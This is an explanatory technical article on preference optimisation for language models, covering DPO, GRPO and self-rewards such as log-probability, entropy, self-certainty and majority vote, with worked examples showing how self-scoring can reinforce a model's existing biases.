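# Reward signals beyond a language model's own log-probabilities in preference optimisation

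## How preference optimisation works and where the reward enters

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model to favour better responses over worse ones. Before this stage, developers train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. They then usually fine-tune it on sample answers so that it answers questions, since the raw network might only produce more questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places preference optimisation after that fine-tuning and alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to, for instance, mathematics problems. He associates preference optimisation mostly with style and with tastes that are hard to quantify. The two methods overlap because the same algorithms are used for both.

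Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than experts can write a good one. Training sets for preference optimisation therefore consist largely of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used about a million pairs. At that scale, the effort needed to judge each pair matters, and the easiest signal to obtain is the probability that the model itself assigns to each response.

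### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A sampling procedure picks one token, appends it, and the step repeats. Reinforcement learning has a name for anything that assigns probabilities to actions in this way, a policy, and π(y | x) stands for the probability that the policy π gives response y to prompt x. That probability is the product of the token probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-probability of the response:

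log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability (in natural logarithms) is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11, or −1.02. No term can be positive, so adding a token never raises the total. A fluent answer of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of about −32, or a probability of about two in a hundred trillion. Absolute values therefore mean little, and comparisons between responses of different lengths need care.

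A response's log-probability measures how typical it is of what the model has learned to produce, but not how good it is. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model ought to know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Training on text alone gives the model no reason to favour good responses over typical ones, so a reward has to supply that preference.

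### Reward with a penalty for drift

Most methods in this field start from one objective. Choose the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward, a single number for a whole response, and E is its average over prompts from a dataset and responses sampled from π. Lambert points out that treating the whole response as one action makes the task far simpler than classical reinforcement learning, where an agent takes many actions and each changes its situation.

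The second term penalises the policy for diverging from π_ref, the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy normally taken at the end of the fine-tuning stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves probability onto responses that were rare under the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a learned reward is reliable only on text like the text it was fitted to, so a policy that produces very different text may get high scores for nonsense. Second, without the penalty, the policy may end up producing one high-scoring answer over and over.

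The objective has an exact solution, and the way to it is short. Write both terms as one average and divide by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation. What remains to minimise is the average of the log of π(y | x) over π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If that denominator were a probability distribution, the average would be a KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide. It does not sum to one, but dividing by its total over all responses, Z(x), repairs this without affecting the choice of π. So the best policy is

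π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(reward/β). If there are only two responses, one with a reference probability of 90% and a reward of 0, the other with 10% and a reward of 1, the second response's probability rises to 23% with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.5, and over 99.9% with β = 0.1.

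β keeps this meaning from here on: it is the weight of the KL penalty, and so it divides the reward in the exponent. A large β holds the policy close to the reference and a small one lets it chase reward. The number has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

The policy given by the formula always depends on the reference as well as the reward. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability whatever its reward, and if all responses earn the same reward, the policy stays the same as the reference. If the reward is the reference's own log-probability, responses that were already more likely become even more likely relative to the others, an effect called sharpening.

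### From comparisons to a number

The objective needs a numerical reward, whereas the data consist of verdicts such as "this answer is better than that one". The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of response y₁ beating y₂ depends on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

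Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding the same amount to every response's score for a given prompt doesn't change any prediction.

The classical method trains a separate network, the explicit reward model, to produce these scores. Lambert describes the standard design as a language model with one added linear layer that maps the network's internal state at the last token to a score. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the preference pairs, which maximises the probability of the recorded preferences. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the scores to train the policy.

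The hidden score is a strong assumption. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it through utilitarian philosophy and economics, and lists among its premises that all preferences can be quantified and measured. The paper cites economists who doubt this premise, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. It adds that human preferences drift over time, while reinforcement learning assumes a stable function. The model also cannot represent disagreement among raters. If half of them strongly prefer a long answer and the other half a short one, the two answers get equal fitted scores, as they would if no rater had a preference.

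### The DPO loss in three steps

Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) by combining the two formulas above. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model or sampling new responses during training.

The first step solves the closed-form solution for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

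On its own this is no help, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. The second step puts the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and in the difference it cancels. The third step takes the policy under training as π and asks for the parameters that make the recorded verdicts most probable. For each pair the loss is

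−log σ( β log [π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] )

The loss is the same as the explicit reward model's, except that the score is replaced by β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], the scaled log-ratio of policy to reference, called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this substitution loses no generality, because for any reward function there is a log-ratio that differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt, which does not matter. Whether a trained log-ratio ranks new responses as accurately as a separate scorer is an empirical question. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found it less accurate on unfamiliar data.

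DPO's implicit reward depends on how much a response's log-probability has changed from the reference to the policy, not on how high it is. If the chosen response goes from −42 under the reference to −40 under the policy, while the rejected one goes from −34 to −35, then with β = 0.1 their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1. The chosen response ranks higher, with a predicted 57% chance of winning, although the policy still assigns it a far lower probability than the rejected one. At the start of training, the policy and reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero.

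Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair incorrectly and small when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weight the model can degenerate. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* that the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so training can reduce the loss even if the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one's log-probability falls more.

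On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The tests only covered models of up to six billion parameters. In the 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert concludes that reinforcement learning has continued to do better than DPO, despite its added complexity.

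The parameter β plays different roles in DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO that replaces the sigmoid with a squared error. DPO multiplies the log-ratios by β, whereas IPO trains the gap between them towards 1/(2β). In both methods, a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

### A numerical reward in GRPO

Reinforcement learning can use scores directly, without pairs of responses. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and converts the scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the set-up that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, a response earns 1 if its answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. If 4 of 16 responses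 are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the log-probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative. A clip limits how much any one update can gain from changing these probabilities. GRPO uses the group's mean score to estimate the expected reward, whereas PPO needs a second network for this, typically about as large as the policy. A group with identical scores provides no learning signal because every advantage is zero, and DAPO, a variant that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, discards prompts on which no response succeeded.

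GRPO originally included the KL penalty, with β = 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Later work has weakened or removed it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, reports a coefficient of 0.001 and a reference model that the developers replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift from a recent policy rather than from the original one. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty. Without it, the closed-form solution no longer describes the policy that training approaches, and only clipping and the length of the run limit how far the policy moves from its starting point.

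### Who decides, and where the reward is stored

A language model trained with DPO does not ordinarily grade its own responses, although the DPO paper's subtitle calls it "secretly a reward model". The subtitle refers to the form in which training stores the decision about which response is better, which is a separate question from who or what makes that decision.

In their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations in which people had marked the better of two replies. DPO encoded those preferences in the policy's log-probabilities. The same loss can use preferences from any source. For film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive text of each pair. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of DPO whose pairs come from a rule that checks whether the final answer is correct, and also describes a separate reward model trained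 on that rule's judgements.

A separate reward model can still be trained on judgements from a close relative of the policy. For the helpfulness reward in *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of responses four times, shuffling which response came first. They averaged the judgements, kept only pairs with a clear gap, and trained a reward model with its own scoring head on the resulting 66,000 pairs. The policy it scored descends from the base version of DeepSeek-V3. For mathematics and code, the project stored no rewards and instead ran a rule-based check on each response as the policy produced it.

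Self-rewarding methods also use the policy to decide which response is preferred. One way is to sample two responses, mark as chosen whichever scores higher on some quantity computed from the policy's own probabilities, and run DPO on the pair. The loss and training code are the same as with human labels. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy could usefully label new prompts for itself in this way.

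Lin and colleagues later ran a version of that experiment, which shows that the boundary between self-reward and outside reward is a matter of degree. They first trained a policy with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset with preference labels from GPT-4, and then used the policy's implicit reward to label new responses for further rounds. No outside judge looked at the new responses, so the later rounds used self-reward. But the log-ratio used for labelling still reflected what the policy had learned from GPT-4's labels in the first round. A policy never trained on outside labels would have had only its pretraining to draw on.

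## The forms a self-reward can take

A self-reward is any reward computed from the policy's own probabilities or samples, with no outside information. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the self-rewards used for mathematics and similar tasks into two groups. Certainty-based rewards measure how confident the model was while it wrote a response, and ensemble-based rewards measure how much several responses to the same prompt agree. DPO's implicit reward fits neither group well, since it measures how much training has changed a response's probability.

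### Log-probability, its average and the log-ratio

The simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response:

r(x, y) = log π(y | x)

Using a response's total log-probability as the reward favours responses that the model is likely to produce word for word. This reward doesn't take into account the tokens that the model could have written instead, and it tends to favour short responses because each extra token adds a negative term. He and colleagues also list a method that uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm. This keeps the ranking of responses the same but changes the gaps between them. For example, probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion differ by about 0.000001, while their natural logarithms differ by 6.9.

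Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, tested log-probability as a way of choosing among finished responses. They drew up to 50 responses per prompt from each of several models and kept the one with the highest log-probability. This beat picking a response at random on every combination of model and question set, and correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. But accuracy sometimes fell as they drew more samples. One cause was a weak model whose probabilities had little relation to correctness. Another was response length, since GPT-3.5's most probable responses to grade-school arithmetic problems were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

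Dividing by the number of tokens, |y|, removes the automatic penalty on length:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) · log π(y | x)

The average log-probability per token rewards text in which each token is easy to predict, regardless of length. Choosing the highest average is the same as choosing the lowest perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the average generally gave larger gains than the sum. Its weakness is that repetitive text is very easy to predict. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) examined 64 responses per question from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on fairly hard mathematics problems. Perplexity did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones, and it gave disproportionately good scores to responses with no answer at all. Many of those responses had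 no answer because the model repeated itself, stopped early or reasoned for too long.

*SimPO* (2024), a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, uses the same average in its loss, replacing the log-ratio with the average log-probability times β. The labels "chosen" and "rejected" still come from outside, so the method isn't self-rewarding, but it shows that length bias can run in either direction. Picking the winner by summed log-probability favours short responses. If outside labels have already picked a longer response, its summed log-probability starts at a disadvantage, and training has to inflate the probability of long text to compensate. *SimPO* reports that without the division by length, models drifted towards longer and worse responses.

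The third quantity is DPO's implicit reward, β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which measures how much more probable a response is under the current model than under the reference model, regardless of its absolute probability.

These three scores can disagree about the same pair of responses. Suppose response A has 4 tokens, each with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.4 under the reference, while response B has 10 tokens, each with probability 0.7 under both. With β = 1:

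| Response | Sum | Average | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (4 tokens) | −2.77 | −0.69 | +0.89 |
| B (10 tokens) | −3.57 | −0.36 | 0 |

A wins on the sum and the log-ratio, and B wins on the average, because the three scores measure different things. The model assigns each token of B a higher probability than each token of A, so B has the better average. But B has ten tokens and A has four, so B's smaller penalties add up to a larger total. If B had stopped after seven tokens, it would have won on the sum too, with −2.50. A wins on the log-ratio because training raised the probability of A's tokens and left B's unchanged.

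Anyone who uses "the model's own probability" as a reward therefore has to choose one of these quantities, and the choice can reverse which response in a pair is labelled as preferred.

### Entropy and self-certainty

The scores above use only the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the response. Two popular self-rewards use the model's whole distribution over the vocabulary at each step. Write pₜ for the distribution at step t. The entropy reward is

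r(x, y) = −(1/|y|) · Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

and v runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, so the reward is high when the model had little doubt about what to write next. It ignores which token the sampler then picked. If a model gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33 whichever comes up, while the log-probability is −0.11 for the common token and −2.30 for the rare one. On average over many draws from the distribution, the log-probability of the next token equals minus the entropy, so the two rewards differ mainly in how much the luck of the draw affects them.

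The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes three ways of using entropy without labels. Developers can fine-tune the model directly to lower the entropy of its outputs, use negative entropy as the reward in reinforcement learning, or adjust the model's output probabilities as it answers, without changing its weights.

Self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues introduced, measures how far each distribution lies from the uniform distribution U, in which all V tokens of the vocabulary are equally likely:

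r(x, y) = (1/|y|) · Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ), where KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) · Σᵥ log(V · p(v))

He and colleagues call raising self-certainty "functionally similar" to lowering entropy, and both reward concentrated distributions. Negative entropy equals KL(p ‖ U) − log V, so it is also a divergence from uniform, up to a constant, but with the two distributions swapped. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so the likely tokens dominate, whereas self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, and almost all of them are tokens the model would hardly ever write at that point. Pushing tiny probabilities closer to zero therefore raises self-certainty a great deal but barely affects entropy.

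Entropy and self-certainty can rank distributions in opposite orders. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of four tokens gives 91% to one token and 3% to each of the others. The entropy is 0.40 and the self-certainty is 1.27. If the model instead gives 49.9% to each of two tokens and 0.1% to each of the other two, the entropy rises to 0.71, indicating less confidence, yet the self-certainty rises to 2.42, indicating more. Self-certainty is high in the second case because two of the tokens have almost no probability, even though the other two are equally likely.

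Kang and colleagues preferred self-certainty on empirical grounds. They used each measure to choose one response out of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 on a set of recent mathematics problems. Accuracy with self-certainty kept improving up to 64 responses, whereas accuracy with the other measures levelled off or fell after 16. The other measures also gave higher scores to longer responses, while self-certainty was almost unrelated to length. These results concern choosing among the outputs of a fixed model. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) made self-certainty the only reward in GRPO, in place of the check against a known answer. Training can change a model's probabilities in ways that raise the score, so a measure that works for selection may still fail as a training reward.

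Both rewards average over all the tokens in a response, so a response with a few very uncertain steps can still score well if most of its steps are easy. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, sorted each response's tokens from most to least certain and trained separate models, each rewarded with the mean certainty of one band of tokens. Rewarding the most certain tenth gave fast gains that later largely disappeared, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early improvement. Their method compares responses at several points along this ranking, and one response beats another if it is more certain at enough of these points. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other responses to the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. This is harder to achieve than a high average, but the reward is still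 computed only from self-certainty scores.

### Confidence in the answer and majority vote

For a mathematics problem, most of the tokens in a response are explanation, and only a few state the result. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, score those few and skip the rest. If a is the final answer and c the reasoning that comes before it, their reward is the mean probability of the answer tokens:

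r(x, y) = (1/|a|) · Σₜ π(aₜ | x, c, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

This rewards reasoning that leaves the model confident in its answer. It ignores how probable the reasoning was, so it doesn't penalise an unusual argument, or a bad one that leaves the model confident. A related method in He and colleagues' list uses the gap in probability between the most probable and second most probable token at each position in the answer. Both methods use the answer the model itself gave. Measuring the probability of a known correct answer would bring in outside information, so it would not be a self-reward.

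Du and colleagues compared their score with other methods that need no extra training, on a test where the model has to pick the one correct solution out of ten. Random choice gets 10%. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, answer confidence scored 27%, prompting the model to grade each solution scored 13%, and perplexity over the whole solution scored 2%. Perplexity did far worse than chance, so the solution the model found easiest to predict was usually wrong. The candidate solutions came from 14 different models, which makes this test harder than ranking the model's own samples. Huang and colleagues found that log-probability does carry some information when a model ranks its own samples.

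Du and colleagues also trained models with DPO on pairs chosen partly by this score. In those experiments, they used known answers to sort the solutions into correct and incorrect, and used confidence only to decide which correct–incorrect pairs to keep.

Majority vote needs no access to probabilities. The model answers the same prompt N times, a program extracts the final answers, and each response earns

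r(x, y) = 1 if its answer is the most common one, and 0 otherwise

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) uses a graded version of majority vote. A program groups the sampled responses by meaning, and each response's reward is the fraction of samples in its group. If five of eight responses answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9, majority vote gives each response a reward of 1 for answering 12 and 0 for answering 15 or 9. The graded version gives 0.63, 0.25 and 0.13 respectively.

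Although voting looks like a poll of independent witnesses, all the votes come from one distribution. Huang and colleagues point out that the share of samples with a given answer estimates a quantity defined by the model's probabilities alone:

Σ π(y′ | x), summed over all responses y′ that end in the same answer as y

With enough samples, the vote identifies the answer to which the model gives the most total probability, which can differ from the answer in its single most probable response. Suppose the model can reach the answer 12 through a hundred differently worded solutions, each with a probability of 0.4%, and the answer 15 through one solution with a probability of 2%. The solution ending in 15 has the highest log-probability, but 12 wins the vote by 40% to 2%. Voting ignores wording and reasoning, which helps when many valid arguments lead to the same answer.

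In Kang and colleagues' tests, voting was also more accurate than picking the response with the highest self-certainty. On the MATH problem set with 64 samples, voting got 63.4% right and self-certainty 56.7%. Giving more votes to more certain responses raised accuracy slightly, to 64.1%. Voting requires many samples per prompt and answers that a program can compare, but a poem or a piece of advice has no final answer to count. Grouping responses by meaning only partly relaxes the need for comparable answers.

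### One round of self-labelled DPO

Any of these scores can be used to label preference pairs. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the log-ratio, and called their method DICE. They started with two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, that had already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, the dataset labelled by GPT-4.

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
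2. A program computes the log-probability of each response under the current policy and under the previous reference model, and multiplies the difference by β.
3. The response with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the response with the lowest score the rejected one. The other 14 drop out.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs for 300 steps, with a frozen copy of the current policy as the new reference.
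5. The updated policy writes new responses, and the next round begins.

Scoring and training use different reference models. During training, the reference is a copy of the current policy. Scoring against that copy would give every response a zero, because the policy and reference would be identical, so the program scores each response against the model from one round earlier. From the second round on, the log-ratio measures what the model learned in the previous round, and GPT-4's judgements affect the score only indirectly.

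Used without correction, the log-ratio strongly favoured long responses: the chosen one was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the original preference labels. The form of the score can amplify it, because a log-ratio adds up over tokens. In the example above, A's tokens each became 25% more probable and A scored 0.89. If B's ten tokens had each become just 10% more probable, B would have scored 0.95 and overtaken it. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty proportional to length,

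r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − α · (length of y in characters)

and searched for the α at which chosen and rejected responses had about the same average length. They also mixed original UltraFeedback pairs back into the training data, to limit the damage from wrong self-labels.

Chen and colleagues evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with reference answers and adjusts the win rate for length. After two rounds, the win rate of the seven-billion-parameter model rose from 12.7% to 20.7%, and that of the eight-billion-parameter model rose from 18.2% to 27.6%. Two further rounds of DPO on the old pairs instead raised the larger model's win rate only to 21.0% and lowered the smaller model's to 5.0%. Prompting the models to grade their own responses also gave smaller gains than Chen and colleagues' method.

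The length penalty accounts for much of this. When Chen and colleagues trained the smaller model for one round on self-labelled pairs alone, its win rate was 18.9% with the penalty and 13.3% without it, hardly better than where it started. Doubling the penalty lowered the win rate to 14.4% and made answers less than half as long. So the raw log-ratio was a poor labeller in this setting, but it became a useful one once the researchers corrected it, using what they knew about how such rewards go wrong. Mixing in the original pairs made little difference in the first round, raising the win rate to 19.0%.

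The AlpacaEval 2 gains may be somewhat overstated, because Chen and colleagues chose β by its results on that benchmark, though they did the same for the competing methods. The judge is also closely related to the model that labelled UltraFeedback, so part of the gain may be a better fit to GPT-4's preferences. The same caution applies to a check on 500 response pairs, in which the log-ratio agreed with GPT-4o's preference 70% of the time, compared with 62% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions, scores also rose from 10.2% to 18.5% and from 22.3% to 39.1%, with a Mistral model as the judge. The improvement stopped after three rounds, and Chen and colleagues warn that the process can collapse if the first round of DPO produces a poor implicit reward.

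A loop can also start from the plain log-probability, with no earlier preference training. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse such a loop mathematically. In each round, the policy samples two responses, y and y′, to each prompt, and the reward is log π under the current policy. The update, which Huang and colleagues also study, keeps the size of the gap between the two scores, whereas a DPO label records only which score was higher. It minimises the square of

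β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − β · log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]

The reward gap between A and B is 0.79. With β = 1 and a perfect fit, training raises A's log-probability relative to B's by 0.79, so A's lead doubles to 1.59, and the next round starts from there.

Fu and colleagues justify their choice of reward partly by citing Du and colleagues' claim that raw log-probability can outperform trained reward models. Fu and colleagues appear to mean the test with ten solutions, but confidence in the answer tokens was the score that did well in that test. Perplexity, which uses the log-probability of the whole response, came last among the untrained methods.

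### Why a self-reward cannot supply missing facts

Every score in this section is a function of the prompt, the model's weights and the random draws that produced the samples. The log-ratio also depends on the reference model's weights. None of these inputs changes with the correct answer. If a model has never seen a village's population, its weights are the same whether the true figure is 300 or 3,000, and so is every self-reward it can produce for either answer. Huang and colleagues express this through the data-processing inequality, which implies that processing data cannot add information about its source.

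A self-reward can be useful when the model has the relevant knowledge but seldom uses it on the first attempt. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but no known method efficiently finds the most probable response in the worst case. Scoring many samples is a practical substitute. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, most models produced at least one correct answer among 50 samples for most prompts, so a good score could often select a correct answer, though not on prompts where all 50 were wrong.

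## Why self-scoring reinforces what a model already favours

A reward computed from a model's own log-probabilities strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write. This argument assumes that a response's log-probability reflects how common such text was in training, and that maximising log-probability moves the policy towards the responses it already gave the highest probability. Common text includes stock phrases, short replies and popular mistakes as well as correct answers. If both assumptions hold, training helps where the most likely response is also the best one, but makes a bias worse where it is not.

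### What log-probability measures

Linguists who study grammar with language models want to know whether a sentence is well formed, but a model gives them only the sentence's probability. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) split that probability into two parts: how likely anyone is to express the message, and how likely they are to word it without a mistake. An ungrammatical sentence can therefore be more probable than a grammatical one if its message is more common. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

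Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported this analysis. When two sentences had nearly the same message, the gap between their log-probabilities correlated with people's judgements of their acceptability. Probability was poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when their messages were unrelated. The two responses in a preference pair usually differ in both what they say and how well they say it, so the gap between their log-probabilities reflects how common each message is as well as quality.

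Two responses that mean the same thing can get different scores because of their wording. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to one, so different ways of giving the same answer take probability from each other. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option, and leave the rare phrase "whirlpool bath" with less than "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 correctly picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but picks "Canada" if the correct option reads "U.S. of A."

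Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". This cancels much of the advantage of common wording. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61% to 67% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the whirlpool question. But on HellaSwag, where the model picks the right continuation of a text, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while ranking options by average log-probability per token gave 77.2%.

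*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competition between wordings cannot change which option wins. The total probability of all strings outside the list of options must be smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the top two have 40% and 25%, and unlisted strings have 10%, the first option stays ahead, because adding the whole 10% to the second would bring it to only 35%. Free-form answers of a few hundred tokens never come close to meeting this condition, because paraphrases that nobody sampled hold nearly all the probability.

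Frequency also affects tasks where it should be irrelevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models trained to continue text would be more accurate when the correct answer is a common string, even if the task has only one right answer. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. On a simple cipher, it decoded 51% of messages that were probable sentences and 13% of those that were improbable word sequences. GPT-4 is an old model, but in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If wrong counts cluster on common numbers, both log-probability and majority vote will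 reward them.

Popular mistakes are harder to demonstrate, because nobody knows exactly how often each mistake occurs in a real training collection. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, therefore built artificial collections of 5,000 mathematical problems, in which every problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave correct solutions 59% of the probability when compared with every possible error. Smaller models showed no such preference. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, correct solutions got between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

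So training partly filtered out scattered errors but left a systematic one as probable as the truth. The models were small and the texts artificial. In one variant, where the false rule affected only the first multiplication, the models did favour the correct solution. Still, the main result fits what people find in ordinary text, where a misconception is a systematic error that many writers share. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adds that a model would make some false statements even if every training document were accurate.

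A model can also assign one answer a much higher log-probability when no answer is wrong. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked four models to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, 30 times each. When asked for a random popular butterfly, the fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 answered "Monarch" every time. When asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of samples. The share of prompts where one answer made up more than 65% of samples ranged from 35.8% for Olmo to 77.7% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Only about a quarter of these favourites also dominated when the same question was put in everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. For the rest, a self-reward would reinforce a preference that depended on how the prompt was phrased.

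Vo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which boosts the most likely tokens, so these figures overstate how concentrated the models' underlying probabilities are. Concentration also has causes other than self-reward. In the Olmo series, the share of prompts with a dominant answer was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which relies on outside checks.

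### Log-probability as the thing to maximise

The second premise follows from the formula for the best policy, in which each response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Set the reward to log π_ref(y | x). The exponential then becomes π_ref(y | x) to the power 1/β, and the two factors combine:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^(1 + 1/β) / Z(x)

The exponent is always greater than 1, so raising the probabilities to that power and rescaling them keeps their order but widens every ratio between them. With β = 1 the policy squares each probability, and with β = 0.1 it raises each to the eleventh power. A smaller penalty sharpens the distribution more, but no value of β flattens it.

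Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.50, the right answer 0.30 and another wrong answer 0.20. With β = 1, the new policy's probabilities are proportional to the squares of these, which are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their total, 0.38, gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If the developers then make the new policy the reference and recompute the reward from it, the next round squares the probabilities again. For comparison, the last row below uses a verifier that gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other, with the same β and the reference reset in the same way.

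| Reward and answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reward: common wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Self-reward: right answer | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Self-reward: other wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | < 0.01 |
| Verifier: right answer | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The verifier multiplies the odds of the right answer by e in every round. Self-reward squares the odds each round, so the wrong answer's lead over the right one, initially 1.7 to 1, grows to 2.8, 7.7 and then about 60 to 1. Small differences in the starting policy, which might come only from wording, become large after a few rounds.

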